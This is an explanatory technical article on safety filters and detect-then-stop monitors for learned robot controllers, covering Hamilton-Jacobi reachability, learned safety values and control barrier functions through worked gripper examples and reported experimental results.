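# Safety filters and detect-then-stop monitors for learned robot controllers

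## Two ways to guard a learned robot controller

A learned policy is a robot controller trained from data rather than written by hand. It maps what the robot senses to the robot's next action. One widely studied kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "wash the cup", into robot actions. Training can make a policy skilful without making it safe. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a test in which changes to the camera view cut one VLA's success rate on a standard benchmark from 95.3% to 16.8%. The training examples also contain little information about danger. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that demonstrations rarely include collisions, slips or dropped objects.

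Engineers can put a guard around the policy in two ways. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes before the robot carries it out, and replaces or corrects any action that would make a failure unavoidable. A detect-then-stop monitor lets the actions through, but it watches the robot, computes a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm triggers a protective stop, which brings the robot to a standstill. Neither guard requires retraining the policy or understanding how it works internally.

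### Unsafe before anything has gone wrong

Control engineers describe a robot and its surroundings by a state, a list of quantities that is enough to predict what happens next. For an arm in a kitchen, the list might hold the joint angles, the joint speeds and the position of a glass. At each control cycle the robot applies an action, such as a set of motor torques. A disturbance is anything the model does not predict, including motor wear and modelling error. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write the system as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ), where the next state depends on the present state x, the action u and the disturbance d.

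The failure set contains the states that count as failure, such as a collision or a spilled drink. All other states form the constraint set. People have to define the failure set, which is difficult in a household. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table. A failure set that covers only collisions between the arm and other objects would not include the broken pitcher.

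Even if the failure set is complete, a robot that is currently outside it can still be unsafe. Hsu and colleagues point out that a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it is already unsafe, even though it hasn't hit anything. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car in a bend. After a fraction of a second of wrong steering, the car is still on the road, but it may be at a position and speed from which it will leave the road whatever the driver does next.

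The same thing happens with a gripper on a kitchen table. If it moves towards a glass at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 0.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.0625 m, or 6.25 cm.

The unsafe set contains all failure states and all states from which failure can no longer be avoided. A safe set contains no failure states, and some control policy can keep the robot inside it forever. This second property is called controlled invariance. A set Ω is controlled-invariant if there is a policy π such that, from every state x in Ω, the next state f(x, π(x), d) is also in Ω, where d is a disturbance. The robust version requires this for every disturbance within a stated bound. The condition covers only one step, but it applies again at each new state, so a robot that starts in Ω and follows π stays there forever. Engineers therefore don't have to simulate an infinite future.

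Finding some safe set is easy. In a room where nothing else moves, the states in which the robot stands still and touches nothing form a safe set, and the robot can stay in it by never moving. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers would not want such a robot. A useful guard needs a large safe set, ideally the maximal one, which contains every state from which some policy can still avoid failure. With a smaller set, the guard refuses actions that would have been harmless. The share of safe actions that a filter refuses or a monitor interrupts is its conservatism.

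### What a safety filter establishes before each action

The two guards differ in two ways. The first is whether the guard tests where the proposed action leads or evidence of what has already happened. The second is whether the fallback policy, the behaviour that takes over when the guard intervenes, is known to work from the state in which the guard triggers it.

A safety filter checks where the controller's action would lead and, if built correctly, intervenes only from states where its fallback works. Hsu and colleagues divide every such filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses the same division. It reports that earlier work focused mostly on the monitor and the fallback, and comparatively little on the handover between them.

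In each control cycle, the policy proposes an action, and the monitor tests whether the fallback could still keep the robot out of the failure set after that action, under every disturbance within the bound. If so, the action goes through; otherwise the filter substitutes one that passes the test. The fallback's own next action always passes, because the previous cycle's test confirmed that the fallback works from the robot's present state. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a state the monitor approves will never enter the failure set, no matter what the policy proposes. The proof assumes that the model, the disturbance bound and the robot's estimate of its own state are correct, but it assumes nothing about the policy, so the method suits a neural network that nobody can verify.

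The fallback may never run. The filter only has to preserve the option of running it.

In one of their examples, a wheeled robot explores a building it has no map of, and nothing else in the building moves. The filter allows an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps, on floor it has already seen to be free. When the filter rejects an action, the robot brakes while it still has room to stop. Stopping therefore does not distinguish a monitor from a filter, since this filter's fallback is also a stop.

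Filters also differ in how much they change the policy's commands. Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal filter as one that keeps the robot within its constraints while minimizing the total change to the policy's commands over all future time. This usually can't be computed because the policy's future commands are not known in advance, so practical filters approximate it one cycle at a time. Some switch to the fallback, while others look for the smallest correction that passes the safety test. The test may use a safety value function, which is negative exactly where failure can no longer be avoided, or a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of a safe set.

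### What a detect-then-stop monitor leaves open

A detect-then-stop monitor responds to evidence of what has already happened, such as odd motion, a stalled task, or camera images unlike those in the training data. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes one for a VLA-controlled arm. At each step, the monitor accumulates evidence that a learned barrier function no longer holds for the observed motion. It needs no model of the robot's dynamics, and evaluating the barrier takes 0.42 milliseconds per step. On an alarm, the system sets the motion command to zero and the joint brakes lock the arm.

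In 180 test runs with a fault, the arm left its safe set 83 times when nothing intervened and 19 times with the monitor and stop switched on. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault. Most of the 19 failures came from a drawer task in which a 25-newton force disturbed the arm and from a bowl task with large rotations. In those runs the arm left the safe set within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm. A better threshold might prevent some of these failures, but any method that waits for evidence will react with some delay.

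The other weakness is the stop itself, because a monitor of this kind locks the brakes whether the hand is empty or full, and its alarm doesn't indicate whether locking them is a good idea. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, argues that in general a safe stop, a backup controller and a call for human help each need their own validity conditions. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, had a Franka arm carry an open container, 80 mm across and filled with water to 60 mm, and stopped it in mid-motion. A stop that ignored the liquid took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water surface by 26.4°. A stop that modelled the liquid took 0.99 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.0°. From a different point in the same motion, both stops took about 0.7 seconds and the tilts were 8.9° and 5.7° respectively, so the gentler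 stop does not always take longer. When it does, the alarm has to come earlier. Tsai and colleagues likewise conclude that if a person steps into the path of a robot carrying a full container and the danger is detected too late, the robot cannot avoid both the person and a spill.

### Guards in between

The two designs overlap. Every filter contains a monitor, and many filters intervene only at the edge of the safe set. In the interior they pass every action unchanged, so most of the time such a filter behaves like a monitor that has detected nothing. The two differ at the edge, where the filter takes over while its fallback still works. Gao and colleagues stress that it does so even if no alarm has sounded.

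Some recent systems combine a feature of filters with a feature of monitors. Shan and colleagues work with a world-action model, a policy that predicts future camera images along with its actions. Before the robot executes a chunk (a short sequence of commands), the model generates a rough picture of the outcome, and a small separate network scores the risk in 32 milliseconds. Like a filter, the system blocks the chunk if the score reaches a threshold. The robot then makes a short retreat, in simulation back towards where the last accepted chunk began, and three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop. Neither the retreat nor the stop is certified to be safe from the state in which it starts, so on the second question the system is closer to a monitor.

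Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, train a monitor to predict whether an emergency stop would succeed. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, so its emergency stop has to be a controlled movement into a stable stance, and that movement does not succeed from every state. They replay states from ordinary operation in a simulator, trigger the stop in each, and record whether the robot reaches the stance without a fall or a forbidden collision. A neural network learns from these records to estimate the probability of a successful stop. When the estimate for the current state drops below a chosen level, the robot stops at once, before a safe stop becomes impossible. Like other monitors, the network judges the current state rather than the proposed action. It checks whether the fallback will work, which a plain monitor does not,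 but it relies on a learned estimate where a filter in the strict sense has a proof.

### Three kinds of guarantee

"Safe" can mean at least three things in this literature, and the same word often covers all of them.

The strongest claim, called a robust guarantee, is that the robot stays out of the failure set for every disturbance within a stated bound. Hsu and colleagues reject the common complaint that such work seeks absolute safety. A robust guarantee specifies a class of failures and the conditions under which they will not occur, and it does not cover disturbances larger than the bound.

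Under a probabilistic guarantee, the chance that the robot never enters the failure set is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, so failures can happen even if every assumption is correct. Hsu and colleagues think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare mishaps may be tolerable, but much less so for a car. Some methods bound the chance of failure over a whole run and others only at each step, and the difference is large. A robot that takes ten steps a second, with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step independently of the rest, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in a minute (600 steps). The event that the probability describes also matters. For example, a bound on how often a monitor raises false alarms does not bound how often the robot does damage.

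The third kind of claim rests only on test results. Shan and colleagues report that their risk check cut the share of simulated trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%, in new scenes of tasks it had trained on, without lowering task success. On a real arm, in 60 trials with staged hazards, the number that ended in a hazardous event fell from 43 to 6. These large reductions are evidence that the check is useful, but they do not bound the rate of harm in a different kitchen. Even if the 60 trials were a random sample of some larger population, 6 hazardous events would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 20%.

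In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) sort the research on robot manipulation in much the same way, into formal, statistical and empirical evidence. Either type of guard can fall into more than one category. A filter built on a learned model may be supported only by test results, and a monitor may have a proven statistical bound. Kim and colleagues also find that formal support is weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as much of housework.

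### Household tasks that require contact

Wiping a table, opening a drawer, pouring a drink and lifting an open bag are all hard to guard with either approach. Each task requires the robot to press, pull or grip something, so its designers cannot put every contact in the failure set. They have to separate the contact that the task needs from the contact that crushes, jams or spills, and the difference often depends on forces and friction that a camera image does not show.

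## How reachability filters find the states from which failure is unavoidable

When a gripper moves straight at a glass, its stopping distance gives the boundary of the unsafe set, but most robots have no such formula. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the boundary from a model of the robot, the limits on its actions and a failure set. The same computation gives the best evasive action in every state. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls HJ reachability the most general computational framework for doing this in nonlinear systems.

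### From a margin to a safety value

The method starts from a margin function g(x), which is negative on the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. Engineers usually use the signed distance, which is the distance from the state to the boundary of the failure set, with a minus sign inside the set. For the gripper, the state consists of the distance d to the glass and the speed v towards it, and the margin is g = d.

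The margin g describes only the present moment. When the gripper is 5 cm from the glass and moving toward it at 0.5 m/s, g is still 5 cm, although the gripper can no longer stop in time. HJ reachability therefore gives each state a second number, the safety value V(x), which is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as well as possible from that state on. V is negative exactly on the unsafe set, and the remaining states form the maximal safe set.

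This definition has a recursive structure. The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is lower, and the robot influences the next state through its action u. Leaving disturbances aside for the moment, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) writes this as a fixed-point equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

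This is the safety Bellman equation. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, whereas here only the single worst moment counts.

To solve it, a computer sets V equal to g, evaluates the right-hand side at every state, replaces the old V with the result and repeats. Each round looks one control cycle further ahead. Suppose the gripper has a cycle of 10 milliseconds, moves at 0.5 m/s and can brake at a = 2 m/s². After ten rounds, V is negative at this speed for every distance below 4 cm. After twenty rounds the edge has moved out to 6 cm, and after twenty-five to 6.25 cm. There it stays, because a gripper that brakes fully has come to rest after a quarter of a second and further rounds change nothing. Hsu and colleagues note that the computation typically settles in finitely many steps in this way. For the gripper the result is

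V = d − v²/(2a)

which is the clearance that remains after the best possible stop. At 10 cm it is 3.75 cm, and at 5 cm it is −1.25 cm.

The equation has more than one solution, so the starting point of the computation matters. A constant lower than every margin satisfies the equation, but it would put every state in the unsafe set. Starting from g and working downwards gives the largest solution, which is the one that matches the definition.

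The evasive policy comes from the same table of values. In each state it picks the action that leads to the highest V, written π*(x) = argmax over u of V(f(x, u)). For the gripper this action is full braking, which keeps V constant because d and v²/(2a) shrink by equal amounts, while any gentler braking lowers V.

The answer is harder to guess for the inverted pendulum that Wabersich and colleagues use as an example than for the gripper. The pendulum has a mass of 2 kg and a length of 1 m, it has to stay within 0.3 radians (17°) of upright, and its motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque. At an angle θ, gravity exerts a torque of 20 sin θ newton-metres, which exceeds the motor's limit beyond about 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is therefore still within the permitted range but certain to fall out of it. Wabersich and colleagues first built a safe set by hand from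 a standard linear controller, but it covered only a small part of the permitted angles and speeds. They then used HJ reachability to compute the largest safe set.

### The disturbance as an opponent

So far the model has been exact. To allow for errors, HJ reachability turns the problem into a pursuit game, an idea that Hsu and colleagues trace to Rufus Isaacs at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. The robot tries to stay out of the failure set and an imaginary opponent, who controls the disturbance, tries to force it in. With w for the disturbance (since d is now the distance), the equation becomes

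V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

where w ranges over a bounded set chosen by the designer. The order of the two operations favours the opponent. The robot commits to an action, and the disturbance then takes whichever value is worst for that action. In the formulation of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the disturbance may respond to what the robot has done up to the present, but cannot anticipate what it will do later.

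Assuming worst-case disturbances is pessimistic, since friction and motor wear don't act to cause failure, but the guarantee depends on this assumption. If V(x) is nonnegative, some action keeps V nonnegative for every w within the bound, so the maximal safe set is robustly controlled-invariant. The guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound, including those that random testing would almost never produce.

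The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside the bound. Suppose the engineers computed V for a braking rate of 2 m/s², but a worn brake or a heavier load reduces the true rate to 1.5 m/s². The true stopping distance from 0.5 m/s is then 0.5²/(2 × 1.5) m, or 8.33 cm. Between 6.25 and 8.33 cm from the glass, the computed V is positive but the true V is negative. A filter that uses the computed V starts to brake at 6.25 cm, and the gripper hits the glass at 0.25 m/s, half its original speed.

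The engineers could instead assume that the braking rate lies between 1.5 and 2 m/s². The opponent always picks 1.5, so V becomes d − v²/3 and the filter acts at 8.33 cm.

| Lowest braking rate assumed in V | True braking rate | Filter first acts at | Result of full braking from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 6.25 cm | stops just at the glass |
| 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 6.25 cm | hits the glass at 0.25 m/s |
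| 1.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 8.33 cm | stops 2.08 cm short |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 8.33 cm | hits the glass at 0.13 m/s |

The wider bound removes 2.08 cm of usable space whenever the brake is healthy. Much of the conservatism of robust filters comes from widening bounds in this way. In the last row, a small excess over the bound led to a slow collision, but the theory does not guarantee this in general.

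### The least-restrictive filter

Once V is available, the filter itself is short. Let u be the action that the learned policy proposes in state x:

- if V(f(x, u, w)) ≥ 0 for every w within the bound, the robot carries out u;
- otherwise it carries out π*(x).

The filter checks every 10 milliseconds, so it acts slightly before the gripper is 6.25 cm from the glass, the distance at which a continuous check would first act. At 6.6 cm, keeping the speed at 0.5 m/s would bring the gripper to 6.1 cm by the next check, where V is −0.15 cm, so the filter rejects that action and brakes. At 7 cm, it allows the same action.

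Hsu and colleagues state in a proposition that a "perfect safety filter" exists. Here, an action is safe if it keeps the next state inside the maximal safe set under every disturbance within the bound. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces any other action with a safe one whenever one exists. This keeps the robot out of the failure set, provided that the robot starts inside the maximal safe set and knows its own state, and that the model and the disturbance bound are correct.

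The
second half of the proposition is that a policy that ignores safety can match the best task performance of any safe policy when its actions pass through the filter, because the filter removes only actions that no safe policy could use. This holds for the policy that performs best with the filter in place. A VLA trained without a filter and wrapped in one afterwards may do much worse, for instance if it keeps proposing the same forbidden motion and makes no progress.

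The filter can also make the robot jerk. When a policy keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set, control switches repeatedly between the policy and the evasive action. Wabersich and colleagues show this with a simpler switching filter on their pendulum, where the motor torque jumps repeatedly near the edge. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) also describes a least-restrictive filter as intervening abruptly, in a task where a robot hand turns an object in its fingers. Control barrier filters, explained in the next section, intervene more gradually.

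### What an exact solution costs

According to the proposition, the perfect filter exists, but Hsu and colleagues add that nobody can compute it for most robots of practical interest.

The standard method stores V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the gripper's two state variables need 10⁴ points, which is trivial. Six variables need 10¹² points, or four terabytes at four bytes per point. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, so its grid would need 10²⁸ points, even without including the position of the glass or the liquid in it. Both Hsu and colleagues and Derajić put the practical limit at about five or six state variables.

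Faster hardware has shortened solving times below that limit. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, ran a solver for graphics processors on a single workstation card. It solves a three-dimensional problem, in which one aircraft avoids another, in 9 milliseconds on a grid with 51 points per dimension. A four-dimensional problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per dimension and 0.22 seconds with 51. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the exponential growth remains and that they "only move the constants". If we extrapolate from the 0.22-second figure, each further dimension multiplies the time by at least 51. Five dimensions would take about 11 seconds, six almost ten minutes, and fourteen roughly 800 million years, assuming the computer had enough memory.

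The speed matters because each solution is valid for only one failure set. When a person moves the glass, g changes and the old V no longer applies. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, argue that it is impractical for a deployed robot to solve the problem again at every change. This is now practical for a wheeled base with three state variables, at least on a workstation graphics card, but not for an arm.

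### What learned approximations gain and give up

A neural network can represent V without a grid by taking a state as input and returning a number. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a learned V for this reason. Its simulated six-joint arm has to carry a cup of coffee past an obstacle, and the state has twelve dimensions, one for each joint's angle and one for each joint's velocity. The state does not include the coffee, which is accounted for by limits on the joint accelerations. A planner without the safety value headed straight for the goal and reached a state from which it could no longer avoid the obstacle.

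Engineers train such networks in two main ways. One is to sample states at random and penalise the network wherever its output violates the continuous-time version of the equation. This method needs an explicit model but no examples of correct values. The other is reinforcement learning, which needs only a simulator, or the robot itself, to generate sequences of states and actions. The network then often learns a value for each state-action pair, so the filter can test a proposed action without predicting the next state. The same idea also works with a world model when the robot has only camera images.

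Reinforcement learning runs into the problem of multiple solutions. Its convergence proofs require each update to bring any two candidate functions closer together, and the safety Bellman equation does not do this. The usual remedy, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* describes, is a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Without disturbances the equation becomes

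V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

This version has a single solution, but it is slightly wrong. For example, if a robot in a state with a margin of 1 is bound to enter, and remain in, a failure state with a margin of −0.1, the true value of the first state is −0.1. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.01, which is positive, so a filter would treat the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. The error shrinks as γ approaches 1, but learning becomes less stable. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, tries to make learning more stable by replacing the one-step training target with a mixture of multi-step targets.

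However engineers train the network, it will be slightly wrong almost everywhere. When V is exact, its sign guarantees safety, but near the edge of the safe set a small error can flip that sign. Derajić points out that low error at the sampled states does not guarantee low error at the states between them. Jang and Xiao add that the error of a learned value has no preferred direction, so a network that has to cover many arrangements of obstacles will treat some unsafe states as safe without warning.

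In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in practice, using a three-dimensional aircraft problem for which they could also compute the exact answer. DeepReach, an established method of the first kind, misclassified only 0.22% of the unsafe states as safe. They then simulated flights from states that the exact solution confirmed as safe, with a pursuer steering straight at the aircraft. Without a filter, 17.8% of the flights ended in a collision. With the DeepReach filter, 4.6% still did, although an exact filter should have prevented them all. The collision rate is probably so much higher than the misclassification rate because a least-restrictive filter lets the policy run right up to the edge of the safe set, where the errors are. The evasive action also comes from the same imperfect network.

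The paper's own method, ConDR, pushes errors to the harmless side by building the constraint that V can never exceed g into the network and training it to undershoot the true value by a small margin. In the same test, the collision rate fell to zero with almost no increase in interventions. Against a stronger, learned pursuer, it was 0.4%. A six-dimensional version was harder, with collision rates of 2.1% and 7.8% against the two pursuers. On a 13-dimensional quadrotor, where no exact solution exists and collisions may have been unavoidable from some starting states, ConDR reduced the collision rate from 8.5% to 5.2%, while DeepReach reduced it only to 8.1%.

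Too much caution can also increase collisions. When Givens and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that keeps the network from undershooting without limit, the network put every state in the unsafe set. The filter then overrode the policy constantly, and 34.8% of flights collided, about twice the rate without a filter. This is probably because such a network no longer distinguishes good evasive actions from bad ones.

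The margin also protects against errors in the model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the aircraft slower than the filter assumed. Collision rates held steady until the mismatch was about as large as the margin, then rose. A margin of 0.02 tolerated a mismatch of about 2%, and a margin of 0.10 tolerated about 10%. But larger margins made the computed unsafe set less accurate.

Statistical testing can recover some of the lost guarantee. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained a network for a 13-dimensional quadrotor that has to fly through a gate. The network classified 3.73% of all states as safe, a small share because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states. By testing simulated flights, they certified a region covering 3.65% of all states. Within it, with near-certainty,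 at most 1% of starting states lead to a failure. This probabilistic guarantee applies to states drawn at random in a simulator and does not cover a policy that steers towards the bad 1%. The check is still useful, because a reinforcement-learning method that they tested for comparison classified 68% of states as safe, but its evasive policy succeeded from none of them.

Feng and colleagues also report accurate values in 80 dimensions, but for an artificial network of coupled variables whose structure allows an exact solution. In their hardware test, a toy racing car completed ten laps without a collision at up to 1.5 m/s with the filter, but collided three times in the first lap without it. An external motion-capture system supplied the car's position.

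A full proof is possible for small networks. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a verification program that checks every state in a region rather than a sample. It confirms that the network's safe set contains no failures and that a fixed fallback policy never leaves it. Their largest example is a three-joint arm that moves in a plane in front of a wall, with six state variables and a network with two 32-unit layers. The proven set contained about 70% of the states from which the fallback stayed safe in simulation, up from 49% with an earlier training method. The proof applies to a second neural network that imitates the arm under its fallback policy, so it holds for the arm itself only if the imitation is exact. A seven-joint arm has fourteen state variables, still well beyond what this method can handle,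 and objects that the arm pushes or grips add more. Feng and colleagues name contact-rich tasks as a weak point of their own method too, because it draws its training states from the whole state space, which is too large to cover in such tasks.

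## How control barrier filters correct each action

A least-restrictive filter does nothing until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, and then it takes over completely. A control barrier filter starts earlier and changes the robot's actions less. It limits how fast the robot may approach the edge, and tightens that limit as the robot gets closer. It also doesn't need the maximal safe set, so engineers can design a filter for robots with far too many state variables for an HJ grid.

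### The barrier condition

The filter uses a function h(x) that is zero or positive on a safe set S and negative outside it. Let ḣ be the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. Because the robot moves continuously, it can leave S only by crossing the edge, where h = 0. By Nagumo's theorem (1942), a robot that starts in S stays there forever if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of the edge, provided that the slope of h is nonzero everywhere on the edge. This means that the robot's motion at the edge must point into S or along the edge.

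A filter could enforce exactly this and nothing more, but then the robot could arrive at the edge at full speed. A control barrier function (CBF) extends the requirement to the whole set:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant times h. At the edge of the set the right-hand side is zero, so the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Inside the set h may fall, but only at a limited rate. With α(h) = 10h, where 10 is in units of 1/s, h(t) can never drop below h(0)e^(−10t), so the robot can use up at most 63% of its remaining margin in a tenth of a second. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) points out that Nagumo's theorem is enough if the only aim is to stay in the set, and argues that the real benefit of a CBF is that it limits how fast the system approaches the edge.

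The function h is a CBF only if every state has at least one action, within the robot's limits, that satisfies the condition. If there are disturbances, that action must satisfy it even under the worst disturbance within the bound.

### Finding the closest permitted action

For most robots the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as in ẋ = A(x) + B(x)u, where A is the motion without any action and B describes how the action changes it. Then ḣ = ∇h(x)·(A(x) + B(x)u), with ∇h the gradient of h, and the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. In each control cycle the filter takes the policy's proposal u_p and solves

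minimise ‖u − u_p‖² over all u within the actuator limits,

subject to ∇h(x)·(A(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve very quickly. If the proposal already meets the condition, the solution is the proposal itself.

For the gripper that moves towards a glass, take h = d − v²/(2a), the clearance that remains after the best possible stop, with a = 2 m/s². Let u be the acceleration towards the glass. The distance d shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

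ḣ = −v − vu/a.

With α(h) = 10h, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(10h/v − 1).

At d = 10 cm and v = 0.5 m/s, h is 3.75 cm and the bound is 2 × (0.75 − 1) = −0.5 m/s². The gripper has to brake at a quarter of its full braking rate. At h = 0, the bound is −2 m/s², which is full braking.

| Distance to the glass, at 0.5 m/s | h | Barrier filter permits | Least-restrictive filter permits |
|---|---|---|---|
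| 15 cm | 8.75 cm | up to +1.5 m/s² | anything |
| 11.25 cm | 5 cm | no speeding up | anything |
| 10 cm | 3.75 cm | −0.5 m/s² or harder braking | anything |
| 8 cm | 1.75 cm | −1.3 m/s² or harder braking | anything |
| 6.25 cm | 0 cm | full braking | full braking |

Suppose the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s. The barrier filter starts to slow the gripper 11.25 cm from the glass. Because the gripper loses speed early, the braking peaks at about 1.6 m/s² and then eases off. After 0.32 seconds, the gripper is half a centimetre from the glass and still moving forward slowly. Under the least-restrictive filter, the gripper keeps its full speed until it is 6.25 cm away, then brakes as hard as it can and stops at the glass 0.35 seconds after passing the 11.25 cm point. In this case, the gentler motion takes almost no extra time.

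The constant in α sets the trade-off. With a constant of 2 instead of 10, the filter would intervene at 31.25 cm. With 50, it would intervene at 7.25 cm, close to where the least-restrictive filter does. A low constant makes the filter more conservative even when S is as large as it can be. Wabersich and colleagues note that a barrier filter may change an action even when the policy would have stayed inside the safe set on its own, because the policy approached the edge too fast. In return, the filter stops the motor torque on their pendulum from switching rapidly, and the only jumps left are those in the policy's own commands.

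### Barriers in discrete time

Real controllers act in steps, and Wabersich and colleagues warn that Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart for discrete time. A state that moves in jumps can pass over the edge without ever being on it. The usual discrete-time barrier condition therefore looks at the next state directly:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₖ), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

Applied at every step, the condition gives h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵏh(x₀), which never becomes negative. With η = 1, it reduces to h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ 0, the test used by the least-restrictive filter. For the gripper with a 10-millisecond cycle, η = 0.1 corresponds roughly to α(h) = 10h. At 10 cm and 0.5 m/s, this gives u ≤ −0.49 m/s², almost the same bound as before. However, h(xₖ₊₁) is usually not linear in u, so the problem is no longer a quadratic program and takes longer to solve.

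Many engineers keep the continuous condition and check it often. This works only if the time between checks is short compared with the decay that α permits. Suppose the gripper's filter ran five times a second. At 11.25 cm from the glass, it would let the gripper keep its speed. By the next check the gripper would be 1.25 cm away, and it would hit the glass at 0.45 m/s even under full braking. The discrete condition constrains the state only at each step, so Hsu and colleagues caution that designers must also check safety between steps.

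### When a candidate is not a valid barrier

It is easy to write a function that is positive in good states and negative in bad ones, but difficult to ensure that a permitted action always exists.

Actuator limits are the most common obstacle. If the designer of the gripper's filter assumes stronger brakes than the gripper has, the condition at the edge of the safe set requires more braking than the motors can deliver, and the quadratic program has no solution. An engineer can check the condition with algebra for simple systems, but this is hard for systems with many state variables. Wabersich and colleagues describe finding CBFs systematically, especially under input limits, as an open research question.

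A candidate can also fail because the action does not appear in the condition. The obvious barrier for the gripper is the distance itself, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u, so the gripper's action at that moment can't affect whether the condition −v ≥ −10d holds. The action appears only in the second derivative, which control engineers call having relative degree two. In *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, Morton and Pavone (2025) list joint position limits, collision avoidance and limits on where the hand may go as constraints of relative degree two for a torque-controlled arm. The same constraints have relative degree one if engineers assume that the arm follows velocity commands instantly, but an arm doesn't follow them that well in fast movements.

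The standard remedy is a high-order CBF. It defines a second function, h₂ = ḣ + α(h), and imposes the barrier condition on h₂ instead. For the gripper, h₂ = 10d − v, and using 10 as the constant in both h₂ and the barrier condition gives u ≤ 100d − 20v (in metres and seconds). This constraint includes the action u, but it doesn't account for how hard the gripper can brake. At 0.5 m/s, the filter starts to slow the gripper at 10 cm, which is early enough because the gripper needs 6.25 cm to stop. At 1 m/s, it starts at 20 cm, which is too late because stopping takes 25 cm.

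Several barriers can each be valid and still conflict. If the gripper must brake to avoid the glass ahead but keep its speed to avoid a person's hand approaching from behind, no action satisfies both barriers. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the maximum of two CBFs is also a CBF (under a definition that allows kinks), but it certifies the union of the two safe sets. A robot avoiding two obstacles must stay in their intersection, for which no such theorem holds.

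Morton and Pavone's filter handles many constraints at once. In one simulated run, an operator tried to steer an arm into violating them, and the filter kept all 168 barriers positive while running at over 1000 cycles a second. When barriers conflict, the filter adds a slack variable, which lets the program violate a condition but penalizes the violation heavily. Morton and Pavone say that the relaxed filter "enforces (but does not guarantee) safety in most cases". Derajić adds that with a quadratic penalty on the slack, the relaxed program usually violates the condition slightly whenever the condition forces a correction, even if a fully compliant action exists. The invariance guarantee holds only while the slack is zero.

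### Stalling, and states the barrier ignores

A valid barrier filter keeps the robot in S but can still leave it stuck. Suppose a policy steers a robot hand in a straight line toward a goal behind a box. Near the box, the filter removes the part of the motion directed at the box. If the goal lies straight behind a flat side, no motion is left once the hand is opposite the goal, so the hand stops. A small sideways push doesn't help, because the policy steers the hand back to the same spot. In front of a round obstacle, the same push would send the hand around it. The quadratic program cannot plan a detour because it computes only the smallest change to the current action.

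The correction also depends on how the filter measures the "smallest" change. Morton and Pavone show that if the filter minimises the change in joint commands, the hand can drift away from its task when the policy pushes against a barrier. If it minimises only the change in the hand's motion, the joints may move needlessly. Their filter penalises both kinds of deviation, and measures them in accelerations rather than torques when the arm is torque-controlled.

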